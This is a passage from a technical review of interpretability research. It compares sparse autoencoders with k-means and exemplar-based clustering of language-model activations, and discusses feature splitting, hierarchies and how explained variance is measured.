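The cosine test can't distinguish a latent that combines two parents from a cluster that contains points from both. The centroid of the middle cluster lies between the centroids of its parents, so in a space with more dimensions it can be similar to both. But each point in that cluster belongs to only one parent. Every blue square, in contrast, belongs to both blue and square, and 91% of the tokens that activate the "appellant" latent activate all three of its parents. Only this kind of overlap is incompatible with a partition at the coarser level.

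A strict containment rule can even make the middle cluster appear to have no parent. If a parent has to contain 70% of a child's points, neither of the two larger clusters qualifies, although together they contain all of the middle cluster's points. A fair test of splitting would be to run k-means separately at each dictionary size on the same activations and compare how often its clusters and the autoencoders' features fail to nest. Leask and colleagues compared only autoencoders, so their results show that the dictionaries don't form a tree, but not whether they are less tree-like than separate clusterings would be.

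### Dividing decoder directions into parts

If a latent in a large dictionary combines several broader ones, its decoder direction should be roughly the sum of theirs. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them for each direction.

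One of the 49,152 latents fires on Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents represent science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby divides into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. Other decompositions are less tidy. For example, a latent for the Android operating system includes a meta-latent for Californian cities.

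A tree would have to put Einstein under scientists, Germans or famous people, though none of these is a natural place for him, and it would lose his connections to the others. A sum of these parts can keep all the connections.

To test whether such descriptions are generally accurate, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

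The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. The average of four active meta-latents per latent was also a setting rather than a finding. With only one active, the method would cluster the decoder directions, as any top-1 autoencoder does, and each latent would have a single parent. Without a comparison to that case, it's unclear how much better four parents are than one.

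Many meta-latents also closely match latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which has 3,072 latents and was trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is the best evidence that latents in a large dictionary combine latents from a smaller one, because the broader directions come from a separate training run on different data.

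### Feature families

The latents within a single dictionary can also form a hierarchy. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of abstracts from about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. They looked for feature families, each with a common latent for a broad subject and rarer latents for topics within it. Unlike the parent in a split, the broad latent is still in the dictionary and fires together with its children.

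They found the families in five steps:

1. Keep only latents whose descriptions accurately predict when they fire.
2. For each pair of latents, count the abstracts on which both fire, divide by how often one of them fires, and drop weak links.
3. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop, which produces a structure called a maximum spanning tree.
4. Point each link from the more common latent to the rarer one, and follow the links down from each latent that has none above it.
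5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, and discard families that largely duplicate others.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) describes the results as distinct hierarchical clusters. But a maximum spanning tree has no loops whatever the data, so the tree shape comes from the method. If a latent for blue squares had equally strong links to blue and to square, and another path already connected blue to square, the third step would delete one of the links. Later rounds recover some of what the first one loses, and find overlapping families.

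The rates at which latents fire together are better evidence, because the method doesn't determine them. If the children are alternatives, they should often fire with the parent and seldom with each other. The table compares these two rates. A family counts as clean if a language model could accurately predict from the family's description which abstracts activate it.

| Abstracts | Dictionary size | Active latents | Firing with parent relative to firing with siblings | Latents in a clean family |
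|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 16 | 11.0 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 32 | 11.8 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 64 | 6.9 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 16 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 32 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 64 | 1.2 | 41% |

The astronomy families are fairly close to trees, at least in the two smaller dictionaries. In computer science the children overlap much more, and in the largest dictionary they fire with each other almost as often as with the parent. This may be because machine learning papers often combine several methods and applications, while many astronomy papers concern one kind of object. The largest dictionaries also allow four times as many active latents as the smallest, which makes it easier for siblings to fire together. In every dictionary, most latents were outside the clean families.

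O'Neill and colleagues also matched latents across dictionary sizes by decoder direction. Some latents reappeared almost unchanged, some covered part of an earlier latent's subject, and some had little in common with even their nearest match. So latents without a parent occur in text embeddings as well as in GPT-2.

### Clustering decoder directions

Feature families depend on which latents fire together. Clustering decoder directions is another way to group the latents of one dictionary. Informal experiments on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B used HDBSCAN for this, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and labels the rest as noise.

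Some of the clusters were easy to interpret. One in GPT-2 had 17 latents for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another had five latents for different uses of the word "side", and a third had latents for the days of the week and one for "yesterday". The experimenters suggested that such a cluster might stand in for a single latent of a smaller dictionary, in which case clustering would undo feature splitting. They didn't compare the clusters with the latents of an actual smaller dictionary.

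However, HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the latents as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, it placed at most about 35% in clusters, and it reached that share in only one layer. If most latents came from splits, most should have siblings with similar decoder directions, and far fewer should be labelled as noise. The many isolated latents are consistent with the large share of novel latents in GPT-2, but they may also be due to the algorithm, which relies on differences in density. These are hard to detect in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where most directions are nearly at right angles.

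## How much of an activation does a single cluster capture?

Clustering activations instead of decoder directions allows a direct comparison with sparse autoencoders, because explained variance means the same thing for both. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research made this comparison because he had once regarded good reconstruction as fairly solid evidence for superposition. An autoencoder can reconstruct a 512-dimensional activation quite accurately from about 100 latents, which suggests that activations are sums of a few features. But if activations fall into groups, k-means should reconstruct them about as well without summing features.

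### One cluster per activation in Pythia-70M

Heimersheim used Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose activations have 512 numbers. He ran k-means on a million activations from each of two layers, with as many clusters as public autoencoders for those layers have latents. He also tried a mixed method, which records an activation's position along a few principal directions (found by PCA) and clusters what remains. These are some of his corrected figures for explained variance:

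| Method | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 clusters | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| 16,384 clusters | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 16,364 clusters and 20 directions | 91.2% | 80.5% |
| 16,284 clusters and 100 directions | 95.0% | 87.7% |

One cluster per activation therefore explains between 72% and 87% of the variance. The simpler sparse autoencoders for these layers explain a comparable share, but the better ones often explain more than 90%. Heimersheim concluded that the result is not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

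The table also shows that adding clusters reduces the error slowly. In layer 3, using four times as many clusters removes only 12% of the remaining error. At that rate, halving the error would take about 30 million clusters. Replacing 20 of the 16,384 clusters with 20 directions removes 30% of the error. Much of what a single cluster misses is therefore variation along directions that many clusters share, which a partition can only capture by splitting every cluster further. This doesn't show that the variation consists of sparse features, because every activation uses all 20 directions.

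### The correction

Heimersheim initially reported a stronger result, that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents matched it. Other researchers had trouble reproducing this, and one got only 60% on Pythia. The discussion revealed two mistakes.

Heimersheim's smaller mistake was not subtracting the mean when he calculated the total variance. This made the total too large and raised the clusters' scores by 3 to 8 percentage points.

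The larger one was a mismatch of definitions. Heimersheim divided the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean, as in the definition of explained variance used so far. He took the autoencoders' scores from *SAEBench*, a public benchmark, which computed this ratio for each activation and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 0.5, and another has a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 10. Heimersheim's definition gives 1 − 10.5/101, or about 90%. SAEBench's gives the average of 50% and 90%, which is 70%.

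The second definition gives more weight to activations close to the mean. Heimersheim found that the two definitions gave roughly proportional scores across autoencoders within a layer, so either can rank autoencoders. But he had scored the clusters with one definition and the autoencoders with the other, which made the autoencoders look worse than they were.

One of the researchers who had questioned the figures then ran the comparison on GPT-2. With 3,072 centroids, k-means explained about 87% of the variance, while an autoencoder with 32 active latents explained about 95%. In an earlier attempt on GPT-2, he found that an autoencoder needed about four active latents to match k-means. These were quick checks, and he advised readers to treat them with caution, but they agree with the corrected Pythia figures.

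### Would random data score as well?

K-means explained 87% of the variance in the activations with one cluster per activation. Heimersheim ran k-means on random data and got a similar result, between 70% and 85%, though he had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the number. If that number is right, k-means can score similarly well on data that contain neither clusters nor features, so the 87% is little evidence that the activations contain either.

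Whether this is plausible depends on how the random data vary. Choosing one of 16,384 clusters conveys 14 bits of information, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. If data consist of n independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, a bound from information theory states that a description of b bits leaves at least this share of the variance unexplained:

2^(−2b/n).

For n = 512 and b = 14, the share is 96%, so 16,384 clusters can explain at most about 4% of the variance of new data. For n = 4, the share is less than 1%, so clusters could explain up to 99%, even though the data form one smooth cloud.

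Real activations are much closer to the second case. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a log of one person's experiments on Pythia models, measures their effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_n²),

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is n if all n directions have equal variance and close to 1 if one direction dominates. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M it is about 4, although the activations have 512 numbers. A few directions therefore hold most of the variance, and 16,384 clusters can cover them finely whether or not the points form groups. Heimersheim's random data must also have been very uneven if his figure is correct.

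A more informative control would use random points with the same mean, variances and correlations as the activations. Any advantage of the real activations over these points would come from structure beyond these statistics, such as real clusters.

Another control runs the same text through an untrained network. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained autoencoders with 32 active latents on Pythia-70M and on the same network before training, with random weights. The autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in both, which they attribute to the statistics of the text. Even an untrained network gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, and a few tokens make up a large part of any text, so some activations will resemble each other. They didn't test k-means, but it could benefit from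 the same repetition by giving each common token its own cluster.

### What would a fair comparison be?

K-means and an autoencoder with equally many entries still describe an activation in very different amounts of detail. For GPT-2, choosing one of 3,072 centroids takes about 12 bits. An autoencoder with m latents, k of them active, needs

log₂ C(m, k) + 8k

bits if each latent's value takes 8 bits, the allowance in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*. With 3,072 latents and 32 of them active, this comes to about 253 bits for the choice of latents and 256 for their values. The autoencoder then uses more than 40 times as many bits as k-means to reduce the unexplained variance from 13% to 5%.

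K-means does very well by this measure, but it can't use 509 bits, because that would require 2⁵⁰⁹ clusters, far more than there are activations in any dataset. An autoencoder can use 509 bits with only 3,072 vectors because it combines them. A comparison at equal dictionary size therefore favours the autoencoder, and a comparison at equal bits is impossible beyond a few dozen bits. Heimersheim looked for a way to assign several clusters to each activation, but found none that did much better than assigning one.

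K-means and the autoencoders also encode activations differently. In the GPT-2 comparison, k-means searched for the nearest centroid, to give it the greatest possible advantage. A linear encoder with suitable offsets can make the same choice, so the advantage comes from using only one entry, not from the search. With 32 active latents, an encoder only approximates the best combination. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders explain more variance when an optimisation procedure adjusts the latents' values for each activation, so some of their remaining error comes from their encoders rather than their dictionaries.

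Training may also have disadvantaged the autoencoders. K-means usually goes over the same data many times, and one reader asked whether the autoencoders had seen theirs only once. Heimersheim suspected that the public autoencoders for Pythia-70M were weak. He expected an ideal autoencoder with one active latent to match k-means, and he couldn't explain why some autoencoders with 20 active latents did so badly.

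### Explained variance and the model's predictions

Heimersheim also pointed out that reconstruction accuracy may matter less than the effect on the model of replacing its activations with the reconstructions. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* measured both the accuracy and the effect for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the layer where 16,384 clusters explained 87.4% of the variance. The last column shows how much the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose when reconstructions replaced the activations.

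| Active latents | Training tokens | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 million | 81.0% | 63% |
| 8 | 50 million | 86.3% | 33% |
| 16 | 10 million | 85.5% | 42% |
| 32 | 10 million | 89.1% | 27% |
| 64 | 10 million | 92.2% | 16% |

A single cluster explains more variance here than 8 or 16 latents do. The comparison is rough because the texts were different and the training runs were short. Training the autoencoder with 8 latents for longer added only five percentage points of explained variance but nearly halved the damage to the predictions.

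The two measures can diverge because they weight errors differently. If g is the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which a small change to the activation x raises the loss fastest, then replacing x with x̂ changes the loss by approximately

g · (x̂ − x).

An error at right angles to g has almost no effect on the loss, however large its share of the variance, while a small error along g can raise the loss substantially. In a middle layer of the larger Pythia-410M, an autoencoder with 8 latents explained 96% of the variance, yet the loss rose by about 76%. The participation ratio of that layer is 1.2, so one direction holds nearly all the variance, and any method that reproduces that direction will score high on variance explained. This autoencoder, too, was trained only briefly.

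*ReSAE* (2026) trains autoencoders on the part of each layer's activations that a linear formula cannot predict. It reports that when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once, these autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary ones, even though they explained less variance.

Heimersheim did not measure how replacing activations with their cluster centroids affects the model's predictions, and the effect could be large. If the clusters mostly correspond to tokens, a centroid preserves the identity of the current token but discards much of what the model has computed from earlier tokens. That information may account for little of the variance, but the model needs it to predict the next token.

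### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether good reconstruction shows that an autoencoder has found the right features. They created 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations as sums of about 20 features each. Some features were very common and others extremely rare. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active, to match the data.

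All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. In an easier version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes only the average number of active latents, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

The low recovery rates are less surprising given that the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that finds only 9% of the features can therefore still explain much of the variance. But explained variance was about 71% in both cases, so it did not distinguish the autoencoder that found 9% of the features from the one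 that found 43%.

For real models, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had random parts. The table shows results on Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 73,700 latents, of which 160 are active on average. The probing score measures how accurately one latent can identify a concept such as sentiment; guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

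| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays near its random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version in the second row comes close to full training on all three measures. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, which still allows as much as 36% of a vector's squared length to lie in a new, learned direction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows only about 10%, explained variance fell to 69%.

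Full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues tested, so reconstruction is evidence that an autoencoder has learned something. The gap can be much wider on other data. On embeddings of satellite data, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that trained autoencoders with 16 active latents left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for a fixed random decoder. But explained variance doesn't show whether the learned directions are features. A sparse autoencoder, one with a largely random decoder, and k-means can all reach around 80%, so a score at that level is not evidence for one account of the activations over another.

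### Larger models

One reader of Heimersheim's post doubted that k-means would do as well on larger models. He argued that small models have mostly token-level features, so one cluster per activation may be enough, whereas an activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once. Researchers have since built methods on regions of activation space, including *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The closest test of the reader's point is *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which initialised mixtures of factor analysers with k-means centroids and gave each region a centroid and ten directions of its own.

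Shafran and colleagues divided activations into up to 32,000 regions. They found that the regions in Gemma-2-2B mostly followed particular tokens, while those in the larger Llama-3.1-8B mostly followed broad topics. Readers might expect this difference from the models' sizes, but the models also differ in design. They did not report how much variance the centroids alone explain, but they tested how much the centroids contribute to controlling Gemma-2-2B's answers.

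Centroids alone were enough for facts about places. When the researchers used only centroids to change the continent the model assigned to a place, the score was 86%, the same as with the directions within each region included, and the results for language and country hardly changed. When the task was to change which answer position the model pointed to on multiple-choice questions, leaving out those directions lowered the score from 80% to 39%. The position of the correct answer can combine with any question on any topic, so a partition would need a separate region for every combination to capture it.

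## What does clustering activations directly find?

Researchers clustered the activations of neural networks decades before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. In a well-known early example, Elman (1990) trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of artificial sentences, then built a cluster tree from its activations. The tree separated nouns from verbs, although the input did not label parts of speech.

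### Elman's tree

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 digits, all 0 except for a 1 in a position unique to that word, so all the words were equally far apart at the start. The network was recurrent: its main layer of 150 units received the current word together with a copy of the layer's previous values, so its activations could also depend on earlier words.

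After training, Elman recorded the activation for each of the 27,354 words in the stream, averaged the activations for each vocabulary word, and clustered the 29 averages. The clustering first separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that never do, and those that sometimes do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Words in each class occur in similar positions in the sentences, so similar activations help the network make the right predictions for them.

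Averaging could have produced some of this structure by itself. Nouns of one kind tend to follow the same words, and each activation depends partly on the previous words, so the averages for those nouns would be similar even in an untrained network. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual activations. The upper levels of the tree stayed the same, and no activation ended up in another word's branch. Each word's branch divided further by context.

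In the cluster tree's branch for "boy", activations from the beginning of a sentence mostly formed one group and those from the end another. The branch for "girl" divided in the same way. Elman described this as a repeated spatial relationship, in which two occurrences of one word differ much as two occurrences of another word do. A tree has to make this division separately under each noun. If the differences are the same, a single direction for position in the sentence, added to each noun's vector, would describe them all.

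### Structure in the text or in the network?

Chater and Conkey (1992) repeated the experiment in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, but their network predicted less accurately than Elman's, and its tree separated nouns from verbs poorly. The clusters became much better when they averaged the activations by the word the network had to predict instead of the word it had just received. The tree therefore depends on how researchers group the activations before clustering them.

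They then left out the network. For each word, they calculated from the text how likely every other word was to come next, and clustered the words by these probabilities. The result was very similar to the tree they had obtained by averaging over the current word. In related work on real English text, simple counts of neighbouring words also produced meaningful categories. From this work, Thornton (1994) argued in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* that trees like Elman's are mainly evidence about the statistics of the training text, not about the network.

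A network has to learn these statistics to predict words well, so we should expect its activations to reflect them. A tree can show that activations for nouns are close together, but not that the network uses a category of nouns. Evidence for that has to come from changing the activations and measuring the effect on the network's predictions.

### A tree from BERT

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan et al., 2022) applies hierarchical clustering to a much larger language model, using about 210,000 words of news text. It builds the tree from the bottom up with Ward's rule, which merges the two clusters that least increase the total squared distance to the centroids, the same quantity that k-means minimises. It cuts the tree into 1,000 clusters for each layer.

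Annotators then looked at 279 clusters from the last layer and found a meaningful relation between the words in 243 of them (87%). They also checked whether 187 clusters still made sense when combined with their siblings in the tree, and 142 of them (76%) did. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its sibling contained decimal numbers used for amounts of money.

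The sibling test evaluates the tree as well as the clusters, but it covers only one merge. The sample also left out function words, such as "the" and "in", and any word that occurred more than ten times. Sparse autoencoders often learn many latents for these words.

Many clusters needed more than one label. One consisted of hyphenated adjectives, and another of superlatives ending in "est". A cluster can therefore represent a combination of properties, much as a composed latent can.

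### Repeated k-means on Qwen

In September 2026, an informal study built a tree of clusters from the top down, using nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenter subtracted the mean from each activation and scaled the result to length one, so the clusters depend on an activation's direction from the mean, not on its distance.

The experimenter used k-means to divide a random sample of one million activations into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split every cluster in two until there were 2,048. Each split used only the activations already in that cluster, so the clusters would form a tree whatever the activations were. The nesting is therefore not evidence about the model, though the meanings of the branches could be evidence.

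Some of the 64 clusters were easy to label from their most typical examples, including those for adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and biomedical terms. The noun cluster first divided into physical things and social or abstract things. The physical group then divided into objects and spaces, and the social or abstract group into concepts and groups. This hierarchy looks like Elman's tree, but it comes from a model trained on ordinary text.

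The verb cluster did not divide meaningfully, since both halves contained "is", "was", "are" and "be". Splitting a cluster always produces two halves, even where the data have no natural division, so a tree built this way will contain some arbitrary branches. The study describes selected branches and does not count how many splits were meaningful.

Several of the 2,048 clusters contained the word "in", and all of them came from a single cluster of the original 64. One contained "in" after a verb, another "in" in medical text, and a third "in" at the start of a sentence. They resemble the narrow latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found in large dictionaries, so clustering alone can produce something that looks like feature splitting. But these descriptions can overlap. In a medical article, the "in" of "resulted in" fits the first two, but the partition can assign it to only one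 cluster.

### Coherent examples and causal effects

The experimenter also tested whether the clusters were coherent, using another language model as the judge. The judge received two sets of 20 text snippets and had to identify which set came from a single cluster. One set contained the 20 most typical examples of that cluster, and the other contained one example from each of 20 other clusters. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

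It was right about 97% of the time, and almost as accurate with 64 clusters as with 2,048. For the 65,536 latents of a public sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, it was right only about 79% of the time.

The experimenter gave a good reason to discount this gap. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate examples, so the top 20 were the most typical 0.01%. Each autoencoder latent had only about 39 candidates, so its top 20 were about half of them and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. But the figure of 39 comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of latents. If several latents fired on each activation, the real average was higher, and the difference in candidates explains less of the gap.

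The 97% figure also applies only to the centres of the clusters. A cluster of 161,000 activations could have 20 very similar members near its centroid and much more varied ones further out. Sampling members at random would better test whether the whole cluster has one meaning.

To look for causal effects, the experimenter replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with a vector in the direction of a cluster's centroid, keeping the original activation's distance from the mean. One prompt ended with "import java", which the model normally continued with the name of a Java package. When the experimenter used the cluster for "org", the model continued with a package whose name starts with "org". In another example, using the cluster for full stops made the model begin a new sentence after "was".

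These two examples show that a centroid can carry enough information to stand in for a token. They don't show that the cluster isolates one property, because the intervention replaces almost everything in the activation. An activation copied from a real "org" token might have had the same effect. A stronger test would change one property of the token and leave the rest unchanged.

### How Exemplar Partitioning works

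K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jessica Rumbelow sets a distance instead, and the number of clusters follows from the data. Each cluster, or region, has an exemplar, which is a real activation that the model produced. The method has five steps:

1. Take a sample of activations and estimate their centre μ. Replace each activation a with (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖, so that only its direction from the centre matters.
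2. Measure the distances between pairs in the sample, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Set the threshold at a chosen percentile p of these distances. With p = 10, about 10% of pairs are closer together than the threshold.
3. Go through a long stream of activations. If an activation is within the threshold of an existing exemplar, add it to the region of the nearest one. Otherwise, make it the exemplar of a new region.
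4. Stop when a whole batch of activations produces no new exemplars.
5. Assign any later activation to its nearest exemplar, however far away that is.

The eight points on the number line, labeled in order from a = 0 to h = 34, show how the third step works with ordinary distances and no rescaling. A threshold of 5 produces {a, b}, {c, d}, {e, f} and {g, h}, and a threshold of 15 produces {a, b, c, d} and {e, f, g, h}. These partitions nest, but partitions from separate runs with different thresholds don't have to.

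The result also depends on the order of the stream. Suppose the threshold is 7 and the points are a = 0, b = 1, c = 6 and d = 8. If they arrive in that order, b and c fall in a's region, but d is too far away and becomes a new exemplar. If c arrives first, a, b and d all fall in its region.

Rumbelow keeps the exemplars fixed because centroids that moved during a single pass over the data often drifted towards the overall mean, and a few huge regions absorbed most of the activations. The method still calculates each region's mean for later use. One dictionary needed only 3.6 million activations, compared with 4 billion for a public autoencoder on the same model.

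To test how much the order mattered, Rumbelow built dictionaries from five different orderings and matched their regions by the direction of their means. Regions were most reproducible when they had many members and those members pointed in similar directions. For the fifth of regions that these two properties predicted to be most reliable, the average cosine similarity between matches was 0.80 to 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the fifth predicted to be least reliable. Where activations are spread evenly, the order of the stream largely determines the boundaries between regions.

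### Detecting concepts

Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, such as biographical information about a person. For each concept, Rumbelow chose the best region using 144 labelled texts and evaluated it on another 72. Half of the texts in each set contained the concept. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

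| Method, Gemma-2-2B | Entries | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled activations | — | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | 5,796 | 0.937 |
| Classifier based on which words occur | — | 0.931 |
| Best sparse autoencoder result | 16,384 | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | 226 | 0.889 |

The best partition scored higher than the best autoencoder, although the benchmark's concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder latents. But a classifier based only on which words occur did almost as well as the partition, so many of these concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary.

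A region can also score high without matching a concept. With 226 regions and 500 concepts, some regions had to serve as detectors for several concepts, yet the average score was 0.889. A region can separate texts about a concept from the other texts in the test even if it covers a much broader subject.

This test also used each region's mean as a direction. It scored a text by the highest cosine similarity between that mean and any of the text's activations, including those outside the region. When Rumbelow used the exemplar instead of the mean, the best partition's result fell from 0.937 to 0.832. The test therefore shows that averages of nearby activations are useful directions, but not that membership of a region is a good detector.

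### What the partition loses

Another test does use membership. It represents each text by the fraction of its tokens in each region, and trains a classifier on these fractions to predict properties such as sentiment, profession or news topic. For each number of regions, the table shows this classifier's accuracy as a share of the accuracy of one trained on the activations themselves. The last two columns show how many regions closely match a latent in a public autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, and how many of the autoencoder's latents closely match a region.

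| Regions | Relative accuracy | Regions with a close match | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 82% | 19.7% | 0.3% |
| 1,193 | 85% | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 89% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% | 10.9% | 6.7% |

The relative accuracies overstate how well the region classifiers perform, because guessing already gets about half of the answers right. The classifier for 203 regions was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the one that used the full activations, so it kept about 62% of the full classifier's advantage over a 50% baseline. The classifier for 20,295 regions kept about 80%. Using a hundred times as many regions therefore recovered about half of the lost advantage.

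To compare regions with latents, Rumbelow took up to 100 of the top-scoring tokens for each. A region and a latent counted as a close match if the F1 score for the overlap between their token sets was above 0.5. At best, about a fifth of the regions had a close match, and this share fell as the regions became smaller.

This test probably underestimates the agreement. A region and a latent could both represent a common word that occurs thousands of times and still have different top hundred examples. The test also compares directions rather than memberships, so it doesn't measure whether regions and firing sets coincide. Still, the low figures don't support the idea that most latents are equivalent to clusters.

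Rumbelow tested reconstruction with the 203-region dictionary, approximating each activation as the centre plus a multiple of one region's direction, as in a top-1 autoencoder. This explained only about 53% of the variance, well below the 72% to 87% that k-means reached on Pythia-70M with thousands of clusters. The models and the number of regions differ too much to compare the methods directly.

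Editing single facts, such as the country a city is in, worked even less well. The partition scored about 0.06 for making the intended change and 0.5 for preserving the other facts, for an average of 0.28. A method that changed nothing could average close to 0.5. Each activation belongs to only one region, so the dictionary has no separate entry for the country, and an edit tends to affect everything else the region represents. The small dictionary may also be partly responsible, since Shafran and colleagues got much better results changing facts about places with centroids.

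### Coloured words and combinations

Rumbelow designed a small experiment to show what finer partitions can and can't separate. Each prompt contained a number and two different colours, as in "40 (blue) red". Three colours gave six ordered pairs, with 50 prompts for each. The partition used the activation at the last token, where the final colour is the current word and the colour in brackets is part of the context.

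The table uses the adjusted Rand index to compare the regions with two ways of labelling the prompts. The index is 1 if two partitions agree exactly and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Percentile p | Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
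| 10 | 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The coarsest partition has one region for each final colour. At finer settings, these regions divide by the colour in brackets, and seven regions match the six pairs almost perfectly. With 29 regions, the pairs break into fragments, perhaps because of the numbers in the prompts. No setting produces a region for all prompts with blue in brackets.

A simple model explains why. Suppose each activation is A times a vector for the final colour plus B times a vector for the colour in brackets, where A is larger than B. Suppose also that vectors for different colours have length one and are at right angles. Then the squared distances between prompts that share one colour are

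same final colour: 2B²

same colour in brackets: 2A².

Since A is larger than B, any threshold wide enough to join "(blue) red" with "(blue) yellow" is also wide enough to join "(blue) red" with "(yellow) red". The colour in brackets can therefore only divide regions formed by the final colour, not form regions of its own.

An additive dictionary could represent the colour in brackets with three latents that fire regardless of the final colour. Rumbelow did not train a sparse autoencoder on these prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that one would learn these latents. The sparsity penalty could instead favour one latent for each pair of colours, as it did for combinations of colours and shapes.

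The number of regions multiplies with each added property, as it did for the twenty yes-or-no properties. The partition separates a property that has little influence on the activation only after it has separated all the stronger ones. A label based on what a region's members share may then mention only the strongest property, even if the region exists because of a weaker one.

A reader of an earlier account of the method raised a similar worry about concepts like happiness. One region might contain happy sentences about sunshine and another happy sentences about food, with no region for happiness in general. This is a failure only if the model has a general representation of happiness. If the model represents the two kinds separately, combining them would be a mistake.

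The colour experiment provides evidence that the missing property is present in the activations. With three regions, the nearest exemplar always corresponds to the final colour and the second-nearest to the colour in brackets. The distances to the other exemplars therefore contain information that is lost when an activation is assigned to a single region.

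## Do split latents mark separate groups or stretches of a continuum?

A latent can split even when the data contain no separate groups. Suppose a network represents temperature along a curve in activation space. A small dictionary might cover the whole curve with one latent, while a larger one might use one latent for cold weather and another for hot. An even larger dictionary could cut the curve into shorter pieces. Each piece would have a sensible description, but its boundaries would be arbitrary, and splitting would have no natural end. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility when they suggested that some features might be continuous families of directions.

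### How the error falls

Clustering on a line shows the difference between groups and a continuum most simply. With points spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier nesting example, the best m clusters each have length 1/m, and their average squared error is

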